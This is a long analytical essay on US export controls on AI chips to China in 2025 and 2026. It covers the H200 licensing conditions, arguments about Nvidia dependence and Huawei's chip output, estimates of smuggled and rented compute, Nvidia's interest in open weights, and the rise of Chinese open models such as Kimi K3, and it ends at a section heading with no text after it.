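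- shipments of the chip to China, measured in TPP, would total no more than half of what American customers had received;
- no military, intelligence or weapons user would receive the chips or rent them;
- the buyer had physical security and a procedure for screening its own customers;
- an independent American laboratory would test chips from every shipment in the United States before export.

The exporter also had to list any intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The condition about American orders had the same aim as the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American buyers priority.

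The 50% limit partly solved the old problem of Nvidia designing chips to fit just inside the rules. If American customers had bought a million H200s, Nvidia could sell up to 500,000 to China. If it designed a new chip only for China, the chip would have no American sales, so Nvidia couldn't sell any there. But the limit applied to each product separately, so it did not cap the total compute China could import. China could buy half as many H200s as American customers had bought, and also half as many MI325Xs.

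The requirement for testing in the United States also let the government collect the president's 25%. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the lighter review covered only exports from the United States, so chips sent straight from Taiwan to China still faced a presumption of denial. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the government simultaneously raised tariffs on chips within the same performance limits. Nvidia would therefore have to bring the chips into the United States, pay a 25% import tariff, have them tested and then export them. An import tariff has much the same practical effect as a tax on exports but is easier to defend in court.

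BIS also put a condition on models, which has received little attention from supporters of open weights. A Chinese buyer that rents out computing power needs BIS's agreement to transfer the weights of models trained on the licensed chips to anyone not named in the licence application. Alibaba, one of the companies later approved to buy the H200, runs a large cloud business and also publishes open models. Taken literally, the condition would stop it from publishing a model trained on those chips, because publishing weights transfers them to everyone. BIS may not have meant this, since the rule contains nothing about published models. But BIS could use the condition to restrict the release of open weights, even if it only licenses chips.

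Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in its announcement that controls should "evolve with changes in technology" and that the sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. His view of controls is close to the sliding scale that Rhodium Group had contrasted with the Biden administration's fixed limit. The H200 was a generation behind Blackwell but still better than anything a Chinese company made.

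### The argument that sales create dependence

Huang, Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, all argued for competing with Huawei for customers. Their argument starts with CUDA, the collection of tools and code that programs use to run on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has built it up since 2007, and it runs only on the company's own hardware. An engineer who wants to move a model to Huawei's Ascend chips has to replace those tools, find the errors this causes and recover the lost speed. A Chinese company that can buy Nvidia's chips therefore has little reason to switch.

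Each order that goes to Nvidia is one that Huawei does not get. Huawei needs revenue to pay for its next generation of chips, and it needs users to report faults and write software that attracts more users. If it has less revenue and fewer users, its chips should improve more slowly, and it will have less to offer buyers in Malaysia or Saudi Arabia. Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) describes the H200 decision as an effort to challenge Huawei by bringing American competition into its home market.

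Krishnan measures success by market share, meaning how much of the world's AI runs on American chips and models. Huang has often said that about half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese, and he wants them to build on American technology. Their choice of hardware matters more because so many Chinese laboratories publish their models. If DeepSeek writes its software for Nvidia's chips, its models will run best on those chips for people who download them in Brazil or India. Those users have a reason to consider buying from Huawei if DeepSeek writes for Huawei's chips instead. A supporter of the chip trade can therefore welcome Chinese open models and still want to influence which hardware they run on.

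Huang was still making this case in April 2026, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country" (quoted in Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

The policy can work only if four conditions hold, and Nvidia's critics dispute all of them. First, Nvidia's sales have to replace Huawei's rather than add to them. Second, switching away from Nvidia has to be so expensive that Chinese companies will stay even though the American or Chinese government could cut off the supply. Third, China's government has to allow the purchases. Fourth, the damage to Huawei has to be worth more to the United States than the extra compute is worth to China, including to its military.

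### Would the sales hurt Huawei?

Whether an Nvidia sale costs Huawei anything depends on how scarce chips are in China. Let D be the number of chips that Chinese companies want at current prices, H the number that Huawei and other Chinese suppliers can make, and N the number that Nvidia sells. If buyers prefer Nvidia's chips, the Chinese suppliers lose

H + N − D

sales when that number is positive, and none otherwise.

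Suppose Chinese companies want 100 chips, Chinese suppliers can make 30, and Nvidia offers 40. The companies buy all 70 and still want more, so Huawei and the other Chinese suppliers lose no sales, while China's supply more than doubles. If Chinese suppliers can make 80, they lose 20 sales and China's supply rises from 80 to 100, so only half of Nvidia's 40 chips replace Chinese ones. The argument that Nvidia's chips displace Chinese ones holds fully only if Chinese suppliers could meet all the demand themselves, and in that case it is hard to see what the export controls were achieving.

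Prices in late 2026 suggest that chips were very scarce. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter, who says that sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips, which Nvidia could not legally sell there, cost more than 20 million yuan. These are unofficial market prices, and China's own import limits helped raise them, but they also suggest that buyers had no good substitute.

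More chips from Nvidia would bring prices down, so Huawei might earn less from each chip even if it sold just as many. That could slow its research somewhat. But if its factories are what limit Huawei, as supporters of chip controls believe, a change in revenue would have little effect on its pace. The size of the effect depends on how many chips Huawei can make, which analysts tried to estimate during 2026.

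### Would developers be unable to leave?

Critics also think the sellers exaggerate how hard it is to switch chips. Most AI developers write in general-purpose frameworks such as PyTorch, which hide many of the differences between chips. A few specialists do the difficult work, and a company as large as Alibaba can afford to hire them. Moving a finished model to another chip is also easier than training a new one on it, because training uses thousands of chips for weeks and a small fault can ruin the result.

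Chinese officials seem to have made use of this difference. According to a July 2026 report by the technology publication The Information, cited by AsiaOne, officials would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training but wanted them to prioritize Chinese chips for inference. A company that does this has to keep its software working on both kinds of hardware, so it becomes less dependent on Nvidia with each model it releases, even while it buys Nvidia's chips.

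Huang is nevertheless right that Chinese developers find Nvidia hard to replace. According to AsiaOne, Chinese chips could not yet match the H200 for training, particularly when developers combined it with Nvidia's software. Prices on the unofficial market are further evidence of this. But by then, Washington had been restricting sales for four years, so developers' attachment to Nvidia evidently did not depend on being able to buy its best chips freely. Freer trade did not stop Huawei from entering the market either. Huawei was already developing its Ascend chips while Nvidia could sell the H20 without a licence, though Huawei might have grown faster without that competition.

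### What China did with its permission to buy

Sacks had doubts within days of the H200 announcement. "They're rejecting our chips," he said on December 12, 2025, citing news reports. He thought China had figured out the American strategy and preferred domestic chips.

American officials continued to issue licences, approving sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. But by April, three months after the rule took effect, no H200 had reached a Chinese customer under it. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported that in July more buyers had licences but deliveries were still negligible.

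The first deliveries came in August, when China's government gave ByteDance and Tencent import licences case by case. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips and that most of these had to stay outside the mainland. By early November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. The Information had reported that total approvals might stay below 200,000.

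Meanwhile, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters in the story AsiaOne carried. That is 12 times the basic three-year limit that the AI Diffusion Rule would have set for a country such as India or Poland. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster notes, so licensed chips stored there had already passed the American controls but still needed Beijing's permission.

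The figure of 600,000 chips may be too high. Nvidia reported selling $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. At Erwin's top American price of $15,000 for an H100, 600,000 chips would have cost $9 billion, and Li had found almost no deliveries before that quarter. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stockpile as sold, or the two sources were wrong about its size. Either way, far more chips had left the United States than China had let in.

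On November 17, Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. Huang had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). BIS had announced its limits on remote access the day before Kress spoke. Harvey Jones, the chair of Nvidia's board, said that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace" (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

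Technopolis News concluded that Nvidia had withdrawn to avoid antagonizing Washington. That may be part of the reason, since the company also set up a board committee on national security and export controls that day. But Nvidia would have had little reason to keep shipping chips to a warehouse in Hong Kong even if nobody in Washington had objected.

China's refusal supports part of each side's argument. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks that Beijing would rather create demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on Nvidia's better chips. This suggests that Chinese officials believed the first half of the dependence argument. They expected large imports to hold back Chinese chipmakers, and they accepted a shortage of compute to prevent that. But a policy of making a rival dependent works only if the rival cooperates. Once Chinese officials understood the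 aim, which Lutnick and Sacks had announced on television, they could buy the chips they needed most for training and reserve the rest of the market for Chinese companies.

The episode was therefore only a partial test. It showed that the American government could not create dependence by issuing licences, but not how a million H200s would have affected Huawei, because China never let them in.

Chinese companies may still become dependent on less powerful products. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules, at a combined list price of more than $35 billion. This suggests that Chinese buyers still want Nvidia's products when they can get them. But much can go wrong between order and delivery, as it did with the H200s in Hong Kong. Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter assumed no revenue from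 data-centre computing in China, according to *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, TechPowerUp's reprint of the company's results.

### Nvidia's interest in free models

Nvidia argues for open weights as energetically as it argued for selling chips to China. In September 2026 it agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish and download open models. More than 18 million people use the site to share over 3 million models, including more than 500 released by Nvidia. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) wrote that open models let start-ups, universities and public institutions use advanced AI without training every model from scratch.

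Chip sellers have a reason to like free models, because anyone who downloads one still needs chips to run it. When models cost less, more hospitals can afford the whole system, and they have more money left for hardware. Economists call such products complements, meaning that when one gets cheaper, people buy more of the other.

Open models also make Nvidia less dependent on its largest customers. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, so a business that pays Google for access to a closed model may never use an Nvidia chip. If a handful of such companies supplied most of the world's AI, Nvidia would depend on buyers that were also its competitors. Thousands of smaller companies running open models are much better customers for Nvidia, because almost none of them can design a chip. *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B* (Cirrone, 2026) describes Nvidia's purchase of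 Hugging Face as a bet on open-source AI as competition from major customers grows.

Supporting open weights and opposing chip controls therefore both help Nvidia's business, because open weights increase the number of people who need chips and looser controls increase the number who may buy them. A libertarian reaches the same two positions from a principle about the limits of government, but Nvidia could hold both without any view on that principle.

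Nvidia's promises about the Hugging Face deal fit this explanation less well. Huang said that the site would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it. A company interested only in hardware sales might have favoured its own chips. But doing so could drive developers away from the site and might lead regulators to object to the purchase. The promises will be stronger evidence against the explanation if Nvidia keeps them after the deal is complete.

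Nvidia's direct sales to China have become too small a part of its business to fully explain its position. H20 sales made up about 12% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter when the government restricted the chip. Licensed sales to China made up about 2% in the quarter before the halt, while total revenue had doubled in a year. If Nvidia can sell nearly everything it makes to other customers, it loses little by giving up H200 sales in China.

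Nvidia also sells to China indirectly. The investment bank Jefferies, cited by Technopolis News, estimated that the November limits on remote access could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue in the following year, or 10% to 14% of its annual revenue at the latest quarterly rate. Critics trace as much as 20% of its revenue to Chinese demand, much of it through data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. The first estimate is a forecast and the second comes from critics, but they suggest that the company had much more at stake in the rules for the rest of Asia than in its licences for China.

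Huang also had a long-term reason to fear Huawei, which could compete with Nvidia everywhere else if it first became strong in China. Sacks described the same danger as a strategic one, so one cannot tell from Huang's words whether he was thinking of his shareholders or his country. Sacks and Krishnan did not work for Nvidia, and its profits do not explain why they found the argument convincing, although Huang's lobbying may have helped persuade them.

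Nvidia's argument could still be right despite its financial interest, and the company probably knows more than any outsider about how hard it is to leave CUDA. But that interest is a good reason to look for evidence from other sources, such as prices in Shenzhen or the decisions of Chinese officials. This evidence supports Huang's claim that Chinese developers want his chips, but it gives much less support to his claim that selling more of them would have held Huawei back. Amodei's arguments for chip controls need the same scrutiny, since he also has a commercial interest in the outcome.

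## The first half of 2026: evidence on compute, smuggling and Chinese open models

Much of the dispute over chips is about quantities. Nvidia's sales can take customers from Huawei only if Huawei has enough chips to serve them. Controls can't keep China short of compute if Chinese companies can make up the difference by smuggling chips or renting them abroad. In 2025 both camps relied heavily on anecdotes and forecasts. By the middle of 2026 several research groups had estimated China's chip supply, and some published new figures that autumn.

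Most of them count in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that could perform as many 8-bit operations a second as the chips being counted. Like TPP, this unit does not account for memory. An H20 counts as about 0.15 of an H100, although it runs many models faster.

### How many chips Huawei can make

Soon after President Trump approved H200 sales in December 2025, McGuire estimated in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that Huawei would produce about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. He multiplied the number of chips each company might make by the performance in its published plans. He deliberately favored Huawei in these estimates, assuming it would make twice as many chips in 2025 as the highest public estimate. His median case assumes half as many chips and puts Huawei under 3%, falling to 1% in 2027.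 Huawei falls further behind even as it makes more chips, because Nvidia's chips improve faster. McGuire expected Nvidia's best chip to be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by late 2027, up from about five times.

IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) counts in units of the B300, a Blackwell chip worth about 3.8 H100s. It gives a range of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents for Huawei in 2026, against 6.89 million for American chip designers:

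62,000 ÷ 6,890,000 ≈ 0.9%

160,000 ÷ 6,890,000 ≈ 2.3%

The low figure comes from SemiAnalysis, which expected manufacturing bottlenecks to cut Huawei's output, and the high one from Bloomberg, which expected it to grow. IFP's American total also includes chips designed by companies such as Google and Amazon. Against Nvidia's 4.34 million alone, Huawei's share would be 1.4% to 3.7%.

In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a newer estimate based on how much memory Huawei could obtain for each type of chip.

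| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei's output | Compared with | Huawei's share |
|---|---|---|---:|
| IFP | 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents | All American designers | 0.9% to 2.3% |
| IFP, recalculated | 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents | Nvidia | 1.4% to 3.7% |
| McGuire, median case | 1 million chips | Nvidia | about 2% |
| McGuire, generous case | 2 million chips | Nvidia | about 4% |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents | Nvidia | 3.8% |

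Epoch AI's figure for Huawei is about 45% higher than the top of IFP's range, so forecasters in 2025 underestimated Huawei. They also underestimated Nvidia, by about 40%, so Huawei's share barely changed. The agreement among the three analyses is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all of them drew on SemiAnalysis's work.

Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. The United States restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024, but Chinese companies had already stockpiled more than 10 million stacks. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that only 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips that year will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 will use a slower kind, which is adequate for processing a user's prompt but less suitable for writing the answer.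 The rest will depend on stockpiled or smuggled memory. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

This suggests that controls on memory and chipmaking machines hold Huawei back more than the ban on finished Nvidia chips. One could therefore support the controls on memory and machines and still want to sell finished chips. But the estimates make it hard to argue that such sales would take many customers from Huawei. McGuire considered exports of 3 million H200s in 2026, which would be more than three times Huawei's output that year in H100-equivalents. Because chips are so scarce, the H200s would mostly add to China's supply and replace very few Huawei chips.

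Some American officials had concluded that Huawei could make many more chips, "a few million" Ascend 910Cs in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*. If that meant 3 million, Huawei's output would have been about 10% of Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia, enough to compete for some foreign customers. But Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported in September that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips abroad. The warning that countries denied Nvidia's chips would buy Huawei's was therefore premature, at least for 2026.

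### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two methods to estimate how much compute smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of the compute inside China and about 3% of the world's.

It first listed cases from indictments and news reports, totaling nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of dealers in China's unofficial market by the number of chips each might sell, then added an allowance for buyers who didn't use a dealer. This gave 700,000.

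The detection rate matters most in the first method. Suppose that 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases really reached China. If journalists and investigators had found a quarter of all smuggling, the true total would be

150,000 ÷ 0.25 = 600,000.

A detection rate of 80% would imply a total of about 190,000, and a rate of 10% would imply 1.5 million. Epoch AI considered any rate in that range plausible. Its median estimate was about 25%, based partly on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not apply well to chip smuggling.

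Other estimates are similar. CNAS (2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, gives 452,000 H100-equivalents in total. But Epoch AI borrowed part of its dealer method from CNAS, and ChinaTalk used the CNAS estimate for 2024, so the three estimates are not independent.

Trade records are a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but it doesn't show what was in the servers and covers only one route.

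Two cases make up almost 90% of the computing power on Epoch AI's list of diverted chips. They involve Megaspeed, the Singapore company that American officials were examining, and Super Micro, an American server maker and one of Nvidia's largest customers. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged a co-founder and board member of Super Micro, along with others, over an alleged scheme to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. According to the indictment, as Epoch AI describes it, the servers went to a front company that could not have stored or used so many, and brokers then sent most of them on to China. Prosecutors say $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. Epoch AI therefore assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth reached China.

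In *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to a Senate committee, former National Security Council official Feith (2026) says this would be the largest export-control case in American history. He also cites a Reuters report that Super Micro's buyers included two Chinese universities with close ties to the military. The charges are still allegations, but ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000 because of this one case.

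If Epoch AI's median is right, smugglers brought in more compute than China bought legally, so the ban on sales is widely evaded. The compute smuggled through 2025 is still small by American standards, at less than 3% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026 alone. Smuggled chips can also sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which buyers would not pay if they could get enough chips elsewhere.

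### Renting chips abroad

Until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed the rules in November 2026, it was generally legal for a Chinese company to rent chips in a Malaysian data centre and log in from Beijing. ChinaTalk's estimates from the spring of 2026 suggest that this kind of remote access was the largest source of compute for Chinese companies.

| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of total |
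|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 36% |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 100% |

A separate ChinaTalk analysis, which worked backwards from the compute that Chinese models need, also reached about 2.8 million. The figure for rented chips is the least certain. ChinaTalk added up reported projects, such as a large cluster that ByteDance uses in Johor, Malaysia, and allowed for undiscovered ones. None of the four large American cloud companies would tell ChinaTalk how much of their compute served Chinese customers.

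King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated upper and lower limits on the amount Chinese companies rent. The upper limit was about 9 million H100-equivalents, the number available for anyone to rent out of the roughly 20 million sold from 2022 to 2025. The lower limit was about 670,000, the number accounted for by press reports and company statements. King thought the true figure was probably close to the lower limit.

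ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can train large models on rented chips, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That delay would matter if they combined clusters in several countries, but much less if they trained a model inside a single large data centre, where the chips exchange data locally and the engineers only send instructions and collect results.

By the table's estimates, China got about half of its compute from legal purchases and rentals and only a sixth from smuggling, which differs from the usual picture of how it gets around the controls. Better policing alone would therefore have left most of China's supply of American-designed chips untouched. Chips from foreign designers, nearly all of them American, supplied an estimated two-thirds of China's compute. Chip-trade supporters want Chinese developers to depend on American technology, and after more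 than three years of controls, those developers still did to a large extent.

The November 2026 limits on remote access could reduce the largest of the four sources. All these estimates come from before those limits.

### Huawei's data centre and DeepSeek's use of Ascend chips

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at about 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents, up from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025. Epoch AI's researchers used satellite images to judge which buildings were operating, from signs such as moving fans on the cooling towers, and to estimate the site's power from its cooling equipment. They combined this with company disclosures and the efficiency of Huawei's chips.

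*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes the Horinger site as one of the largest AI data centres in China. It has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That implies Colossus 2 has nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, or about two-fifths of ChinaTalk's estimate for all the compute Chinese companies owned or rented. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. China has plenty of electricity for such sites, and their size depends more on the supply and efficiency of its chips.

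DeepSeek has had mixed results with Huawei's chips. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and went back to Nvidia. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that DeepSeek still produced most of its output on Western hardware.

DeepSeek has since made a much larger commitment to Huawei. Gerke reports in *Huawei Ascend 950DT* that it plans a gigawatt-scale cluster of Huawei's newest chips, with about six times Horinger's current power. At the power use per chip that Epoch AI projects for Horinger's next building, a gigawatt would run more than 500,000 of these chips. Epoch AI expected Huawei to make about 320,000 of them in 2026, so the plan depends on a large increase in production.

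Other Chinese developers are also moving to domestic hardware. Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. Epoch AI thinks that heavy use by leading laboratories could help Huawei find and fix faults in its software, as it has helped Nvidia. Chip-trade supporters warned that the controls would push Chinese developers into this kind of cooperation. In 2026 the process had only begun, because Huawei's software was still years behind Nvidia's and Chinese laboratories still chose Nvidia chips when they could get them.

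### How close Chinese models came, and how far they spread

One way to measure a Chinese model's lag is to find when an American model first reached the same score on a set of tests. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, compares OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In January 2026 Kimi scored 47 on an index of many tests, the same as GPT-5.2. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 only in December, so the lag on this index was less than two months. Kimi also cost a quarter as much to use.

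That comparison is the most favorable to China. On another composite of 39 tests, Luong found the best American models still slightly ahead, though the gap had narrowed sharply in 2025. Test scores can also overstate a model's general ability if its developer trained it with those tests in mind. Luong's data end before Moonshot released its Kimi K3 models.

The gap in computing power was much wider. Luong gives estimates of 5 × 10²⁶ operations for training xAI's Grok 4, the largest American training run in the comparison, and 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, a ratio of about 33 to 1. A lead of that size had not given American models a comparable lead in test scores, although supporters of chip controls had argued that compute decides who leads in AI.

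Chinese open models also spread quickly. They overtook American ones in total downloads from Hugging Face in August 2025, and late that year they made up seven of the ten most downloaded models. Developers had published more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. Luong also cites a partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) who estimated that 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models, but this was a rough guess, not based on a survey. Download counts are also an imperfect measure of use, since one company's software may download the same file thousands of times. The most popular model in late 2025 was a small ByteDance program that writes captions for videos.

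Chinese open models are widely used but have not yet brought in much income. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Free weights and low prices explain part of this, and a shortage of chips for serving paying customers may also contribute.

Chinese executives say the compute shortage is real. McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly called compute its biggest constraint, most recently in its December 2025 technical paper for V3.2. Feith cites similar statements from leaders at Alibaba and Tencent. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reports that executives played down China's chances of overtaking the United States. They might exaggerate to win subsidies or excuse a weak product, but they also have a reason to keep quiet about shortages, because the Chinese government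 wants to hear that domestic chips are good enough.

However, the shortage affects only some kinds of chips and some places. Luong notes that data centres in three regions with subsidised electricity, including Inner Mongolia, ran at only 20% to 30% of capacity despite government support. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese company Z.ai, has also written that China's high-quality data are scattered and that this is a leading bottleneck.

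### Whether scarcity made Chinese laboratories efficient and open

Some critics of the controls argue that a lack of chips forced Chinese laboratories to become efficient, and that this led them to publish their models. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* connects limits on compute with efficient Chinese models and "the recent open source boom". If this is right, the controls helped create the open models that now compete with American ones. There is much better evidence that the lack of chips made the laboratories efficient than that this led them to publish their models.

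Scarcity probably encouraged efficiency. DeepSeek's engineers reprogrammed the H800 to cope with its slow links, which they would have had no reason to do with an H100. SemiAnalysis describes how Chinese companies adapted to their limits, for example by handling more requests together on each chip. Chinese laboratories also rely heavily on the mixture-of-experts design, in which a model uses only some of its weights for each token. Moonshot's Kimi K2, for example, uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters. But DeepSeek did not invent this design, and the French company Mistral used it in Mixtral 8x7B without facing any American ban. Mistral was short of chips because it had less money than its American rivals. Any developer with less compute than its competitors has a reason to economise, whatever caused the shortage.

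It is more doubtful that the chip shortage led Chinese laboratories to release open models. The idea is plausible, because a laboratory without enough chips to serve the world can publish its weights and let users run the models on their own chips. Chinese laboratories can also build on one another's open models instead of repeating the same training. The timing is consistent with this explanation. Epoch AI's database, which Luong uses, contains 32 Chinese open models up to 2022 and 337 up to 2025, and the open ones first outnumbered the closed ones in 2023, the year after the first chip controls. But 2023 was also the year after ChatGPT appeared, when companies everywhere began to release language models.

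The Chinese government began encouraging open-source AI in its 2017 national plan, five years before the controls. Companies also had commercial reasons. Chinese customers are less willing to pay for software, so a company loses less by giving a model away, and a popular free model helps an unknown start-up attract staff, investors and customers. Companies don't have to be short of computing power to release open models, since Meta published its Llama models for strategic reasons while it had some of the largest computing clusters in the world.

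Distillation from American models could explain part of the efficiency. Feith says that Chinese laboratories do this at scale, although nobody outside them knows how much of their progress comes from it. Distillation could also make it cheaper to release a model openly, because a company that spent less on the model has less to lose.

Luong calls it "an open question" whether China chose openness or adapted to necessity. Comparing companies could help answer it, because if chip scarcity is the main cause, the companies with the most chips should publish the least. Luong's counts are national totals, so they don't allow this comparison.

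Luong's own argument is about what Chinese openness will achieve through two loops. In the first, developers download open models, improve them and publish the results, which others improve again. The evidence for this loop is fairly good, because the derived models and downloads can be counted. In the second, factories use small open models, collect data from their machines and use the data to make better models. Luong infers from this second loop that China could gain an advantage that chip controls do not reach, because small models need few advanced chips.

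The paper has much less evidence for the second loop. Its example is a factory in Guangdong where AI inspection cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved about $140,000 a year. This shows that a factory can benefit from AI, but not that its data improved any model beyond the factory. The paper also reports Tang's complaint that China's good data is scattered. The government now lets companies list data as an asset on their balance sheets, which may give them a reason to keep it from competitors. Even so, Luong identifies a real limit of chip controls. A country with too few chips to train the largest models can still have enough to run small ones in thousands of factories.

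### What each camp can claim

Supporters of chip controls can argue that China is short of good chips and that Huawei could not make up the shortfall in 2026. This supports their view that selling China large numbers of H200s would have strengthened China more than it weakened Huawei. Three million H200s would have provided more compute than ChinaTalk's estimate of the total that Chinese companies owned or rented.

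These estimates don't show how much of the shortage the controls caused. China's chipmakers were behind before 2022, and none of the estimates covers how many chips they would have made, or how many China would have bought, without American restrictions. Feith argues that the controls do not drive China towards self-sufficiency, because it came to dominate industries such as solar panels and batteries without them. Those examples show that Beijing pursues self-sufficiency anyway, but not that the controls have no effect on its pace. IFP and McGuire misjudged Beijing's restrictions on Nvidia's chips. In late 2025 IFP expected them to be short-lived or limited, and McGuire thought they were almost certainly a negotiating tactic. A year later China was still keeping most of its H200s in Hong Kong.

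Chip-trade supporters can point out that Chinese laboratories used a small fraction of the compute of American ones and came close to them on tests, and that more than a million H100-equivalents probably reached Chinese users through smuggling and rentals. But they can't easily argue both that the controls failed to restrict China's compute and that scarcity caused by the controls made its engineers more efficient, because the compute obtained this way reduced that scarcity. These figures also don't support the claim that Huawei was ready to replace Nvidia around the world.

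Neither camp can expect chip policy to do much about the spread of Chinese open models. A company in Brazil can download Qwen and run it on Nvidia chips it already owns. China's chip shortage limits how many people Alibaba can serve from its own data centres, but not how many can use its published weights. Americans who want fewer people to use those weights have to offer a better open model or restrict the Chinese ones.

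## Summer and autumn 2026: the dispute over Chinese open models

In July 2026 the Trump administration considered restricting Chinese open models. On July 16 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Within a day K3 took first place from Fable 5, then Anthropic's most advanced model, on a widely watched leaderboard for website coding. No Chinese model had led the leaderboard before, according to The Wire China (2026).

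K3 reopened the argument over chips because supporters of the controls had expected a shortage of compute to keep Chinese models behind. One leaderboard for one kind of programming is a narrow test, but if Moonshot had caught up even there, either the controls mattered less than their supporters thought or the company had found a way round them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested the latter on July 22. He said that Moonshot might have run a covert platform to distil American models on a large scale and trained its models on advanced systems it was not authorised to obtain, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). By advanced systems he presumably meant servers with restricted chips. China's Commerce Ministry rejected American allegations of improper distillation on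 July 27 and threatened countermeasures.

The US government had itself made Chinese models more attractive. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reported that in June the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and the government forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and a related model. Meanwhile, Chinese open models were climbing the usage rankings on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, as customers tried to cut costs. A week before K3 appeared, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, complained that such "self-induced whiplash" was driving more American firms to Chinese models (FDD (2026)).

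### The measures the White House considered

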